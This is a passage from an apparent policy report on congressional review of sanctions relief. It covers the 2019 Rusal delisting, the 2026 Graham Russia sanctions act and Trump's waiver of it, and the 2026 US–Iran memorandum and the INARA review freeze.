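Forty-two senators voted against cloture on the Rusal resolution. If three more had voted for it, the main consequence for Trump would have been an embarrassing public veto. CQ's *2019 Key Votes* (2020) records his first veto on March 15, 2019, in a dispute over the border with Mexico. If the Rusal resolution had passed, his first veto would probably have come about two months earlier, while Special Counsel Robert Mueller was still investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election. Trump would have been defending companies linked to Deripaska, an associate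 of Putin who had also had dealings with Paul Manafort, Trump's former campaign chairman.

### What Congress got from the review

The Treasury does not seem to have changed any terms after it sent the notice. The review may have influenced the agreement earlier, since both sides knew during their eight months of talks that Congress would examine the result. The independent directors and the monthly certificates would have helped the Treasury defend the agreement. But the Treasury had other reasons to want them, and none of the accounts identifies a concession it demanded because of Congress.

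The effect on disclosure is easier to show. The law firm Morrison & Foerster (2018) explained that the Treasury would not normally have given notice of a delisting, and did so here because section 216 of the 2017 law required it. Schumer had the nine-page notice printed in the Congressional Record. The companies also agreed to let congressional leaders and committees see the confidential business terms if necessary. Without section 216, the public would probably have learned of the delisting from a press release on the day it happened.

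The most damaging detail became public a few days after the votes, too late to affect them. According to CQ, The New York Times reported that a confidential arrangement with the Treasury would leave Deripaska with majority ownership of En+, and that he had transferred shares in some of his companies to his children before the sanctions. Majority ownership seems to conflict with the 44.95 percent in the notice, but the difference probably comes from how one counts shares held by people and organizations close to him. On January 16, Schumer had already added about 7 percent held by in-laws to Deripaska's own 45 percent, for a total of about 52 percent.

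So senators already had reason to suspect the problem before they voted. The Treasury could answer that owning shares did not mean controlling the company, since independent people would vote the relatives' shares. But a headline about majority ownership might have made the vote harder for a few Republicans, and Schumer needed only three. The full agreement became public later. Because section 216 protects a company's confidential information, most voters may learn about such terms only after the deadline.

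The review also did little to make Trump personally responsible. He had delegated the task of notifying Congress to the Treasury, and Andrea Gacki, the career official who directed its sanctions office, signed the notice. McConnell could therefore present the resolution as an attack on civil servants applying the law. That argument would have been harder to make if Trump had signed the notice, since Democrats were asking whether he was too close to Putin.

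Members of Congress had to take more responsibility than Trump did. Himes warned that anyone who voted against the resolution would "become an expert on this deal" if Deripaska turned out to be in control after all. The votes put 147 Republicans in the two chambers on record against the administration's position. The Washington Examiner's *Republicans join Democrats to rebuke Trump on Russia sanction relief* (2019) expected many people to see this as a rebuke. The votes damaged the administration politically over a delisting it called technical, but the House Republicans among the 147 faced little risk, and Trump got the result he wanted.

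The review probably caused little delay. The Treasury delisted the companies 39 days after the notice, nine days after the 30-day wait ended, and the companies needed some of that time to change their boards and move shares. According to the notice, the agreement still needed approval from several of the parties involved. The wait would have caused more delay if the delisting had been ready to take effect on the day of the notice.

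The Rusal case gave the Treasury more reason to pursue later delistings than to avoid them. It showed that the administration could delist a company despite majority opposition in both chambers, as long as 41 senators blocked cloture. Other companies could also follow Rusal's example by reducing the sanctioned owner's stake, accepting independent directors and letting the Treasury monitor the result. A company with a weaker case might still have decided not to apply because it feared a public fight, but the congressional record would not show this.

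Congress seemed reluctant to fight the president again. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) noted in April that James Risch, the new Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had ruled out "sparring publicly" with Trump and had scheduled no public hearings on new sanctions proposals. It also found that Congress tended to act on Russia after damaging news about Trump rather than after new Russian misconduct. If that is right, the threat of a disapproval vote depended as much on domestic politics as on the merits of the deal.

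Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, had voted for the resolution. In *Brown Statement On Resolution Of Disapproval Of Treasury's Decision*, published by the committee, he said he would insist on regular reports to Congress about how the Treasury enforced the agreement. Section 216 did not require such reports. The companies had to send their monthly certificates to the Treasury, which would also decide whether a breach was serious enough to put them back on the list.

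## Section 216 and Russia sanctions relief since 2021

After the Rusal delisting, section 216 covered a shrinking share of the sanctions on Russia. The Treasury imposed most of the later sanctions under Biden's Executive Order 14024, which section 216 does not list. According to Senator Gallego's office, section 216 does not cover the vast majority of Russia sanctions, including thousands of additions to the sanctions list since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

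The gap did little harm while Biden was adding sanctions. It mattered much more after Trump won the 2024 election, because he could revoke the order on his first day back in office without telling Congress first. Trump did end another of Biden's sanctions programs on Inauguration Day, the one concerning the West Bank, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2025).

### Sanctioning the same companies twice

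On January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office, the State and Treasury departments sanctioned more than 250 targets. In the same package, the Treasury re-designated nearly 100 companies and other entities under Executive Order 13662, a 2014 order that section 216 does cover. Steptoe noted that in its final weeks the administration re-designated many targets previously sanctioned only under the newer order, and thought the aim was probably to stop Trump from withdrawing the sanctions on his own. Arab News' *US imposes fresh round of sanctions against Russia* (2025) also described the package as partly an effort to protect earlier sanctions. Using the older order also increased the risk of secondary sanctions for foreigners who dealt with these companies, according to Skadden's *Russia's Energy, Financial and Defense Sectors Are the Focus* (2025), and this may have been a second motive.

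The re-designation put each company under two sets of sanctions. Trump could lift the set under the newer order without notice, but the company would remain sanctioned under the older one. To lift both sets, he would have to report to Congress and wait out the review period. He could not use his general emergency powers to skip the wait, because the 2017 law expressly allows section 216 to limit them.

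Biden could do this without a vote in Congress by choosing the right order. The method protected only a small fraction of the total, but OSW, a Polish research institute, judged that it covered key Russian financial, energy and defense companies.

As with Rusal, Trump could lift the sanctions after the waiting period unless Congress enacted a resolution of disapproval. News reports exaggerated this limit. Arab News, for example, reported that lifting some of the sanctions would require congressional approval.

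Licenses were another weakness. The Treasury kept a general license in place so that dealings it already permitted under the newer order would also be legal under the older one. A later administration could use a broader license to let business resume with a re-designated bank while leaving it on the sanctions list, and would decide for itself whether the license was important enough to report to Congress.

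### Peace plans and a pause in new sanctions

Trump soon offered Russia sanctions relief as part of a peace settlement. FDD's *On Crimea and Russia Sanctions Relief, Congress Has Leverage* (2025) described an April 2025 framework that combined relief with formal American recognition of Russia's annexation of Crimea. Trump's later 28-point plan reportedly included both, according to *A Law Trump Hated Stands Between Him and Putin*, an opinion article in Kyiv Post. The article predicted that any meaningful relief would meet fierce opposition from both parties in Congress.

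Neither plan required a section 216 report because, unlike INARA, section 216 does not require review of an agreement alone. A president can therefore promise Russia relief and negotiate the details for months before he has to tell Congress. By then the relief may be part of a signed settlement, and a senator who opposes it can be accused of endangering the peace.

If the relief came in stages, each stage would need its own report. Congress could vote on each stage but not on the settlement as a whole, and members might consider the early steps too small to contest. Section 216 probably would not cover recognition of Crimea as Russian, although it does cover lifting the sanctions on trade with Crimea.

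Meanwhile, the administration eased pressure on Russia by adding no new sanctions. Kyiv Post reported that Democratic staff of two Senate committees counted at least 16 rounds of new sanctions and export controls in every six-month period from February 2022 to January 2025, and none in the first six months of Trump's term. The count comes from the president's opponents, but the drop is too large to be explained by how they defined a round. Section 216 does not cover inaction, so Trump did not have to report to Congress.

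The sources don't establish whether the Treasury sent section 216 reports for individual delistings or for licenses involving Russian energy in 2025 or 2026, or whether a member of Congress tried to force a vote on any of them. Delisting a company required a report if the company had been re-designated in January 2025, but not if it was listed only under the newer order. An energy license requires a report if the administration considers the license significant.

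Gallego's bill, the No Oil Profits for Enemies Act, was meant to remove that discretion. According to his office's April 2026 summary, it would treat any license affecting Russian energy as a significant change in policy, so every such license would go to Congress. The rule would last until the Secretary of State certified that Russia had ended the war and credibly committed to a just settlement, including compensation for Ukraine. The bill would also extend section 216 to sanctions under the newer orders. H.R. 2913, a separate bill that the House has passed, also has a section on congressional review of Russia sanctions, according to the text published by Congress.

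### The review and the waiver in the Graham act

The bill that became law came from Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican. It had stalled for months because the White House opposed it, until Graham announced a deal with the administration just before his death in July 2026. According to a second law firm note, Steptoe's *The Lindsey O. Graham Russia Sanctions Act of 2026*, preserving the president's flexibility was reportedly a key concession in that deal.

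The U.S. Senate's *Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced that month, provides that sanctions under Executive Order 14024 and related orders "shall remain in effect". Congress protected Obama's orders the same way in 2017. The bill also requires new sanctions on Russian officials and on banks such as Sberbank and VTB. To terminate any of these measures against Russia, the president must certify that Russia has signed a peace agreement accepted by Ukraine's government and has stopped fighting, after which a review period follows.

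| Feature | Section 216 | Graham bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Review period | 30 days, or 60 in summer | The same |
| Extra wait after passage and after a veto | 12 days, then 10 | None |
| Votes to begin Senate debate | Simple majority | 60 |
| Limit on Senate debate | None without cloture, which takes 60 votes | 10 hours |
| Votes to pass the Senate | Simple majority | 60 |
| Floor vote on a resolution that starts in the House | Not guaranteed | Members can force one |
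| Review of waivers | Yes | No |

The Senate rules in the Graham bill give a majority of fewer than 60 votes less power than section 216 does. In 2019, Schumer used 57 votes to bring the Rusal resolution to the floor over McConnell's objection. Under the Graham bill, 57 votes would not be enough to begin debate. A group of 60 or more senators would do slightly better than under section 216, because the time limit guarantees them a vote on passage.

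Leaving out the extra waits avoids the constitutional objection that Trump and Hemel raised in 2017, but it also leaves Congress less time to override a veto. The president may end the sanctions after 30 days unless Congress has enacted a resolution of disapproval by then. A Senate committee can hold the resolution for ten days, and the president can hold it for up to 12 before vetoing it. That could leave about eight days for both chambers to pass the resolution and override the veto.

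The largest difference is in how waivers work. The president may waive any of the sanctions, restrictions or tariffs if he first certifies to Congress that the waiver is in the national interest and sends a report explaining why. The waiver requires no waiting period and no action by Russia. ComplexDiscovery, an online publication, found the same waiver in the version the Senate passed. The waiver covers "any sanctions provision" in the Russia title, which also contains the freeze on the older sanctions, so a president could argue that he may waive those too. Another clause leaves the Treasury free to issue new general licenses.

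In July 2026, the office of the Senate Republican Leader (2026) described the waiver as consistent with other laws that require sanctions. That is true of the waiver's loose test, but the description omits an important difference from the 2017 Russia law. That law also lets the president waive its sanctions in the national security interest, but under the U.S. Code's *Exceptions, waiver, and termination*, this power is subject to section 216. In 2026, Congress copied much of section 216's review but dropped the requirement that waivers go through it.

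Before the vote, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, warned that the bill had loopholes that would let Trump avoid imposing the sanctions, according to Roll Call's *Robust House majority backs sanctions on Russia and Iran* (2026). In *Myths vs. Facts on the Sanctioning Russia Act of 2026* (2026), FDD Action, which supported the bill, called it a myth that the president would "simply waive" the sanctions. It said waivers were "not free" because they required a signed certification and a report.

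The Senate passed the bill 86 to 11 in August, and the House passed it 262 to 159 on September 16. Most House Democrats opposed it, mainly because it gave Trump new power to impose tariffs on countries that buy Russian energy. The House vote was 19 short of the two thirds needed to override a veto, which helps explain why the sponsors accepted the waiver. The 2017 law had passed both chambers by more than two thirds, but this bill probably needed Trump's signature.

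### Trump's waiver of October 2026

Trump signed the act on September 18 (Ruthven, 2026, *Trump signs Lindsey Graham Russia-Iran sanctions bill into law*). Its sanctions were due to take effect 30 days later, on October 18. Late on Friday, October 16, Trump issued an executive order waiving nearly all of the act's substantive sanctions, tariffs and restrictions on Russia, according to Raufoglu in *Trump Waives Graham Act Sanctions On Russia Before They Take Effect*.

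Mascaro (2026) reported in *Trump's decision to waive Russian sanctions outrages Congress* that the waiver was indefinite and that Trump cited national security. The White House said that enforcing the sanctions would impede talks on a peace agreement and that Trump could still use them later. That position is coherent, since a threat of new sanctions may help in a negotiation. But in July the administration had endorsed the bill as a way to increase the pressure on Russia during the talks.

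Section 216 did not apply, because its list does not include the sanctions in the new act. The act's own waiver clause required a certification and a report but no delay. *Trump's Russia waiver draws instant bipartisan backlash* (Berkowitz, 2026) does not make clear whether Congress had received either before the order. The day after the order, French Hill, an Arkansas Republican who had spoken in favor of the bill in the House, said he had requested a classified briefing on the reasons for it.

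If Trump had sent Congress a notice on October 16 and waited 30 days, the sanctions would have started two days later and stayed in force until at least mid-November. Russian banks and their foreign customers would have felt some of the effects, and Trump would have had to lift sanctions already in force. Members would also have known of the plan before the midterm elections on November 3, and the deadline would have fallen after them. Instead, Trump acted while both chambers were in recess until after the election, and Mascaro thought Congress was unlikely to challenge him before it returned.

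The waiver still hurt Trump politically. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, called it "beyond irresponsible", and John Cornyn of Texas wrote that Graham would have been appalled. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican who was about to leave the House, said that many members would refuse to fund Trump's priorities in the session after the election, and that the president's agenda was "dead". If members carried out that threat, it could hurt Trump more than a failed resolution of disapproval. But they would have to be willing to give up other things they wanted, and most of them, unlike Bacon, would be staying in Congress.

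Trump had already angered members of both parties that month with a deal to import Russian diesel, which he hoped would lower fuel prices before the election. Berkowitz reported a bipartisan effort to overturn it once Congress returned. If the deal depends on a Treasury license, it is a good candidate for section 216 review, because importing fuel from Russia during the war would be hard to call routine. The sources do not show what legal form the deal took or whether the administration sent Congress a report on it.

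### Did the review deter relief, or did presidents avoid it?

Few reports under section 216 are known. The review may have deterred presidents from lifting sanctions, or presidents may have eased the pressure on Russia in ways that required no report. Either would keep the number of reports low, so that number cannot show which explanation is right.

There is some reason to think the review deterred sanctions relief. Biden's officials must have thought it worth having, because they sanctioned the same companies twice. The Rusal case had also shown Trump that even a successful delisting could bring a month of bad publicity and a rebuke from members of his own party. A president considering relief for Sberbank, a much more prominent target, would have had to expect a worse reaction.

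Trump's failure to lift the sanctions that section 216 did not protect suggests that the section deserves little credit for keeping the others in place. From January 2025 until the Graham act became law, he could have revoked Executive Order 14024 at any time without notice. He had not done so by late July 2026, when FDD Action was still warning that he could end most Russia sanctions at will. If the review had been the main obstacle, he would be expected to have lifted the unprotected sanctions and left the protected ones alone. He most likely kept the unprotected sanctions because he wanted to trade them for a peace agreement. He may also have feared a reaction in Congress, but he would have faced that with or without section 216.

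The evidence of avoidance is stronger, at least for 2026. Trump could stop the Graham act's sanctions by termination or by waiver, and he chose the waiver, which had no review period. He could hardly have chosen termination, because it required him to certify a peace agreement and Russia was still fighting. The strict conditions on termination did constrain him, but the waiver gave nearly the same relief. His choice doesn't prove that he was trying to avoid a vote in Congress, because a waiver is also easier to reverse, which suits a president who wants to keep threatening sanctions.

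The pause in new sanctions is harder to interpret. The president did not have to report it to Congress, but a president who wanted better relations with Russia would probably have done the same without section 216. Avoidance in the strict sense means choosing a different route because of the review, and none of the accounts shows that Trump or his advisers did this.

The re-designations of January 2025 could provide a better test. They put nearly 100 entities under the review, while many similar ones remained outside it. The review probably had some effect if, over the next 20 months, the Treasury delisted companies outside the review but none under it, and probably mattered little if the Treasury treated both groups alike. The comparison would have to stop in September 2026, when the Graham act extended a review to the sanctions under the newer order.

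## The 2026 Iran memorandum and sanctions relief during the review period

In June 2026, Trump signed a memorandum with Iran that promised immediate sanctions relief, although INARA froze relief from statutory sanctions for 30 days. He sent the memorandum to Congress the next day, and four days after that, the Treasury licensed the sale of Iranian oil. Trump waived the Graham act's sanctions four months later.

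The memorandum was meant to end a war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers, by attacking ships. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire on April 8 and mediated the talks that followed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. Trump announced the result, the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding, on June 14. He, Iranian president Masoud Pezeshkian, and Pakistan's prime minister signed it three days later, according to NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026).

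| Date (2026) | Event | Day of the review period |
|---|---|---|
| June 14 | Trump announces the memorandum | |
| June 17 | The presidents sign it | |
| June 18 | The White House sends the text to Congress | 0 |
| June 22 | The Treasury publishes a 60-day license for Iranian oil | 4 |
| July 7 | The Treasury revokes the license | 19 |
| July 17 | The time for winding down licensed deals runs out | 29 |
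| July 18 | The 30 days end | 30 |

### The promises and the oil license

Several versions of the memorandum circulated. A senior official first read it aloud to reporters, and Axios' *READ* (2026) warned that its transcript might be inexact. The White House later sent the official text to Congress, and Dawn's *The 'Islamabad MoU' raising hopes for peace in Mideast* (2026) printed it from a copy seen by Reuters. The differences are small. For example, the official text mentions a "satisfactory framework" for Iran's nuclear needs, where the version read to reporters had "statutory framework".

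Three of the 14 paragraphs matter most for INARA. In paragraph 8, Iran reaffirms that it "shall not procure or develop nuclear weapons". The two governments also agree to deal with Iran's enriched uranium by a method they have yet to choose. At a minimum, Iran would dilute it through "down blending on site under the supervision of the IAEA". In paragraph 9, Iran promises to "maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program" until there is a final deal, and the United States promises not to "impose any new sanctions" or send more forces to the region. Paragraph 10 commits the Treasury to "issue waivers for the export of Iranian crude oil" and for related services such as banking and insurance, "immediately upon the signing of this MoU".

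Two other paragraphs explain the hurry. Paragraph 3 allowed 60 days to negotiate the final deal. Under paragraph 13, those negotiations would start only after both sides had begun to carry out several promises, including the one about oil. A 30-day wait would therefore have delayed the talks or used up half the time allowed for them.

The Treasury's license covered the production, sale and delivery of Iranian oil and petrochemicals, including imports into the United States and payments in dollars, according to Just Security's *Expert Q&A*. Orde Kittrie and Miad Maleki, two critics of the deal, estimated in FDD's *Treasury License for Iranian Petroleum Is Unwise* (2026) that it freed about 67 million barrels of stranded oil worth $8 billion to $9 billion. They thought renewed exports could bring in another $120 million to $135 million a day.

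Iran probably earned much less than that. The license did not protect anyone who dealt with the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military that the United States lists as a terrorist organization and that plays a large part in the oil industry. Foreign buyers also still risked secondary sanctions that Congress had required by statute. The State Department can waive those sanctions, but Just Security found no indication that it had. Companies were also wary of relying on relief that might soon end, and it ended after 15 days.

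### Four lawyers who agreed that INARA applied

Jack Goldsmith, who had analyzed the dispute over missing documents in 2015, published *The President is Legally Barred from Waiving Iranian Sanctions* in Executive Functions on June 17. He argued that the memorandum meets the act's definition of an agreement. An agreement must relate to Iran's nuclear program, and the memorandum plainly does, because Iran pledges in it to build no weapon and to keep its program as it is. An agreement must also include the United States or commit it to act, and the promise of oil waivers meets that requirement. He concluded that Trump had to send the memorandum to Congress and wait before waiving sanctions.

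In Just Security, Tess Bridgeman, a former Obama administration lawyer, reached the same conclusion as Goldsmith about what INARA required, although she thinks it is a bad law that Congress should repeal. Kittrie and Duncan Hollis, law professors who had both worked for the State Department, also reached that conclusion. In Small Wars Journal's *Why Hasn't the Trump Administration Complied with the Law* (2026), they say that they disagree about Iran policy but agree that the administration had to comply with INARA or explain why it did not apply.

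It was unclear whether the memorandum was legally binding. Kittrie's article for the International Law and Security Forum, *Five Key Legal Questions*, quotes Hollis as calling its status "decidedly murky". The memorandum uses words typical of a binding agreement, such as "undertake", but has no clauses on amendment, termination or settling disputes. INARA applies either way, because it covers both binding and non-binding agreements.

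Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made it harder to argue that the relief was unrelated to a nuclear agreement. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he announced the license "as part of the framework" with Iran, after Iran committed to reopen the strait and let IAEA inspectors return.

### The papers Congress did not receive

The White House sent Congress the three-page memorandum less than a day after Trump signed it. That met INARA's five-day deadline even if both sides had already signed electronically on June 14, as Vice President JD Vance had said, and the deadline was therefore June 19. INARA also requires the administration to send side agreements, a verification report and a presidential certification, but Kittrie and Hollis found no sign that it had sent any of them by July 1.

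Vance had said publicly that the deal included "gentlemen's agreements", some written and some oral. Steve Witkoff, one of Trump's envoys, reportedly mentioned a side letter in which Iran invited the IAEA to inspect its nuclear sites. In 2015, Obama's officials could say that they did not have the missing documents and the United States was not a party to them. Neither argument applies to an understanding that the Trump administration itself reached with Iran. The side letter is closer to the 2015 case, because it was an invitation from Iran to the agency.

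The verification report would have been awkward to write because the memorandum contains no inspection rules apart from a brief mention of IAEA supervision, and Iran had kept inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites since June 2025. Secretary of State Marco Rubio was responsible for the report. He had tried to toughen INARA as a senator and, according to FDD Action (2026), had reaffirmed Congress's role in reviewing a deal as recently as May 2025.

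The certification was the most difficult of the three. Trump would have had to vouch personally for an agreement that left most of the nuclear questions open. Misztal (2026) called it uncertifiable in the title of *Uncertifiable and Illegal, but Probably Unstoppable*. Kittrie thought a certification would have to present the memorandum as a step toward a final deal that met the act's tests. The requirement could not deter a president from defending a weak agreement if he never signed a certification.

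The missing papers also make it unclear when the review began. In 2015, Corker and Cardin understood that the period would start only when Congress had all the papers. A post that year on the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, defended that reading, arguing that INARA lets a president waive sanctions only if he hands over the papers, though it does not force him to do so. If that is correct, the 30 days never began in 2026 and the freeze never ended. Goldsmith, writing in Lawfare in 2015, called the case for this conclusion decent but not clinching. The June 22 license came during the freeze on either reading.

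### An unpublished legal opinion

Vance told reporters that the administration was "quite confident that we can temporarily lift those sanctions without going to Congress", according to an Agence France-Presse report in Dawn. Semafor reported that his confidence rested on a memo by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Neither Congress nor the public had seen the memo by the end of June, and the department does not appear to have published it since.

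Without the opinion, one can only guess at the administration's reasoning. Goldsmith anticipated several arguments before the license came out. One was that the memorandum only postponed the nuclear questions and so resembled a term sheet, an outline of a later contract. He answered that some of Iran's promises applied immediately, including its promise not to change its nuclear program. INARA's definition is also broad enough to include a term sheet.

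He thought the administration's best argument might be that INARA covers only the 2015 deal. Parts of the act refer by name to the interim deal of 2013, and Congress passed it with Obama's negotiations in mind. But the main duties apply to "the President" and to any nuclear agreement with Iran. Congress also gave the act no expiry date, as Kittrie pointed out. A court would have to ignore the general wording to limit the act to one president.

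Another possible argument was that the freeze begins only if the president sends the agreement to Congress. Goldsmith replied that the act ties the freeze to the periods set for transmission and review, so a president can't escape it by withholding the agreement. The White House sent the text, so the question did not arise.

The administration might also have claimed that the Constitution gives the president exclusive control of diplomacy, and that the freeze interferes with a negotiation still in progress. The Office of Legal Counsel has long held a very broad view of this power. It could have used that view to declare the freeze unconstitutional, or to read the act narrowly and avoid the constitutional question. Goldsmith knew of no Supreme Court decision or historical practice that supports going that far. Congress gave the president the power to waive these sanctions, and Goldsmith saw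 no basis for using it while ignoring the conditions attached to it.

The form of the license suggests that the administration could offer a narrower defense, that it relaxed only restrictions of its own making. INARA bars relief only from statutory sanctions during the review period. Goldsmith wrote that the promised waivers would "presumably" include some of those, but five days later the Treasury issued the license under emergency powers instead, and the State Department apparently left the statutory sanctions alone.

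Kittrie and Maleki have a good reply to this, because INARA also forbids the president to "refrain from applying" statutory sanctions under an agreement with Iran. They argued that the administration was doing this by not enforcing two sanctions laws aimed at Iran's oil trade, even though it had not formally suspended those laws. The promise in paragraph 9 to impose no new sanctions supports their argument, since some of the statutes require the president to sanction foreign companies that buy Iranian oil. A failure to enforce would still have been hard to prove after only two weeks, because sanctions cases usually take longer than that to prepare.

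On the public record, the case that INARA applied is much stronger than the case against. The four lawyers had different views of the deal, and the administration chose not to publish its answer to them.

### Why nobody enforced the freeze

Goldsmith predicted that Trump would go ahead anyway and that neither Congress nor the courts would stop him. He wrote that the executive branch can interpret a law for itself and act on that interpretation, leaving others to challenge it afterward.

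A resolution of disapproval would have needed 60 senators to reach a vote and two thirds of each chamber to override Trump's veto, and his party controlled both. Congress also had little time. JINSA, the pro-Israel think tank that published Misztal's paper, calculated that the July 4 break left the House three working weeks for the review and the Senate two.

A resolution of disapproval was also the wrong remedy, because Congress designed it to stop relief that a president plans to grant after the review period ends. In June 2026, opponents would have needed two thirds of both chambers to forbid relief that INARA already forbade. A new law naming the memorandum would have been harder to explain away than INARA's general wording from 2015, but a president could still have raised the constitutional argument against it.

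Party politics probably weakened the opposition further. The strongest objections to the oil license came from people who wanted a harder line on Iran, including some Republicans furious about the deal. Many of Trump's usual opponents wanted the war to end. Majorities in Congress had recently backed resolutions to end it, although the Senate narrowly rejected the latest one on June 16. For these members, a fight over INARA would have risked the ceasefire.

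None of the accounts of these weeks mentions a vote on a resolution of disapproval. On June 30, Kittrie and Maleki were still urging Congress to block the license. The Treasury revoked it a week later for other reasons.

A lawsuit had little chance because standing would have been hard to establish. A plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the challenged act caused and that a court order could repair. As in 2015, Goldsmith doubted that Congress or its members would qualify, partly because INARA does not authorize them to sue and gives them a vote as their remedy. A business that competes with Iranian oil companies might have lost money, but it would have had to show that the American waivers caused the loss and that an injunction would reverse it. That would have been difficult because world oil prices move for many reasons, particularly during a war.

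Goldsmith thought a contract dispute was more promising. If one company sued another for backing out of an Iranian oil deal, the defendant could argue that the deal had been illegal because INARA barred the sanctions relief that allowed it. He was unsure whether such a case would come up. The July 7 revocation made one somewhat more likely, because buyers then had to put any payment owed to a sanctioned seller into a blocked account in the United States. Unpaid sellers might sue for breach of contract, especially in foreign courts, where an American judge would not rule on INARA.

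Time is also an obstacle to any lawsuit, because a 30-day freeze will normally end before a court can decide whether the president has violated it. Judges are reluctant to rule on a question that no longer has practical consequences.

Companies can sometimes limit what a president does, because a license has little effect if banks and shipping firms do not trust it. In late June, Gibson Dunn's *The U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* advised clients to be cautious because many of the central promises would require congressional review or changes to statutes. But Just Security attributes the license's limited usefulness to the role of the Revolutionary Guards, the lack of State Department waivers and the risk of a sudden reversal, and does not mention fear that the license was illegal under INARA.

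### Whether Congress should repeal INARA

Bridgeman saw three ways for Trump to proceed. He could keep the memorandum from Congress, send it but ignore the freeze, or send it and hold back the relief for about 35 days, including the time allowed for transmission. She thought the first two would go against the rule of law. The third would put peace at risk, in her view, because Iran had accepted a ceasefire in return for immediate relief and might close the strait again if the relief did not arrive. Trump sent the memorandum to Congress but ignored the freeze.

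She proposed that Congress repeal INARA, or at least amend it to allow sanctions relief during the review. She argued that the law's drafters in 2015 had never expected a single document to cover both a ceasefire and a nuclear program. Because Republicans controlled both chambers and a Republican president needed the change, she thought there would be no better time to make it.

This is the most serious argument against a fixed review period, because a month's delay can lead to deaths when the alternative is war. Iran also had unusually little reason to wait for an American promise because, as Bridgeman noted, the United States and Israel had attacked it twice within a year during negotiations.

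But Trump had two other lawful options. He could have asked Congress to end the wait early with a resolution of approval. That would have taken a House majority and probably 60 senators, which was conceivable for a measure to end an unpopular war. His negotiators could also have asked for the oil relief to start on the 31st day. The memorandum already gave the United States 30 days to finish lifting its naval blockade, and Iran 30 days to restore shipping through the strait. The 2015 deal's timetable had also left room for INARA's review. Iran might have refused a delay in 2026, since oil relief before the talks was one of its main demands. None of the accounts shows that American negotiators asked for one.

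Later events give some support to both sides. Trump granted the relief at once, but that was not enough to save the ceasefire, which collapsed within a month. If he had obeyed the law, Iran would have had no licensed oil sales, because the license and the wind-down that followed both fell within the 30 days. A supporter of INARA could say that the freeze is useful because it withholds concessions from an agreement that can't survive a month. Bridgeman could answer that without the oil license, the fighting might have resumed even sooner.

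Hollis and Kittrie argued for compliance mainly on the principle that a president has to follow a law that is still in force, or at least explain why it does not bind him. Kittrie and Maleki added the practical argument that involving Congress would give the administration more reason and more ability to get a better deal.

Trump would also have needed Congress to carry out the final deal. In paragraph 7 of the memorandum, the United States undertakes to terminate "all types of sanctions" on Iran as part of that deal. Kittrie explained that the president could not do this alone, because some statutory sanctions respond to Iran's missile program and human rights abuses, which the memorandum did not address. If the administration expected to ask Congress to vote to end those sanctions, it had good reason not to antagonize members over the first 30 days.

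Congress could also amend INARA more narrowly than Bridgeman proposed, by exempting short, reversible relief during a ceasefire, much as it exempted the interim deal of 2013. This exemption would have covered the June license. But a president could label a lasting concession temporary and keep renewing it, unless Congress limited extensions as it did in 2015.

Repealing INARA or complying with it would at least have been lawful. Instead, the administration ignored the law and Congress left it in force. As a result, INARA has lost much of its power over any future president willing to ignore it, though it still burdens those who obey it.

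### From the July collapse to December 2026

At first the memorandum produced some results. Vance led the American delegation to talks in Switzerland, where Iran committed to invite UN inspectors to its nuclear facilities. But *Vance leads behind-the-scenes push for new Iran deal* (Ravid, 2026) reports that the Revolutionary Guards soon resumed their attacks on ships, causing the memorandum to collapse. The United States responded with air strikes, and on July 7 the Treasury revoked the oil license. Jewish Insider's *U.S. revokes Iran oil sanctions relief after Tehran continues attacks* (2026) reports that an American official called Iran's actions "wholly unacceptable" but said negotiators were still working toward a final deal.

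Trump then ended the memorandum itself, before the 30 days had run out. By July 13, news organizations had quoted him as saying that the ceasefire or the memorandum was "over", according to King & Spalding's *Updated U.S. Sanctions Implications of the U.S.–Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (2026). The next day, 180 of the 290 members of Iran's parliament issued a statement citing his decision as proof that negotiating with the United States was useless. DeCamp (2026), in *Majority of Iranian MPs Say Trump's 'Termination' of MoU*, noted that American aircraft were bombing southern Iran at the time. As in 2018, INARA did not require Trump to notify Congress or wait before abandoning an agreement and restoring sanctions.

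The 60 days for reaching a final deal ended on August 17 without one, and Bessent announced new economic measures against Iran, according to Legis1, a site that summarizes congressional documents. The Congressional Research Service updated its long report on the authority to lift Iran sanctions two days later.

Zengerle (2026), in *Explainer-Can a new US Congress mean an end to the Iran war?*, described the midterm elections of November 3 as a resounding defeat for Republicans and a sign that the public wanted the war to end. Vance wrote the next day that "the reason we lost is the war". The accounts attribute the losses to the war and the prices it raised, and none suggests that voters punished Trump for ignoring INARA.

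Vance had tried to restart negotiations in late October with a letter to Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council. Iran's foreign minister welcomed the letter but saw no need to meet. On November 12, Trump said that the United States did not need a deal and told Vance to concentrate on crime and corruption in American cities, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). The next day, the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan where it believes Iran stores enriched uranium, and asked again for access.

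Despite his new assignment, Vance met Qatari and Emirati officials at the White House on December 3 to coordinate messages to Iran. Ravid (2026) reported in *Scoop* that no direct talks were planned, mainly because Iran wanted the United States to lift sanctions and end its naval blockade first. American officials said they would not make concessions just to get a meeting, and Trump had put off any decision until the new year.

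Iran's demand would again raise the question of whether INARA applies. The act would not apply if Trump eased sanctions entirely on his own initiative. But if he eased them under an understanding that Iran would resume nuclear talks, the act's broad definition of an agreement would probably cover it, and he would have to send Congress the terms and wait 30 days. He could still rely on the Justice Department's opinion after a new Congress takes office on January 3, 2027.

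## Disapproval votes on arms sales, emergencies and nuclear cooperation, 1974–2026

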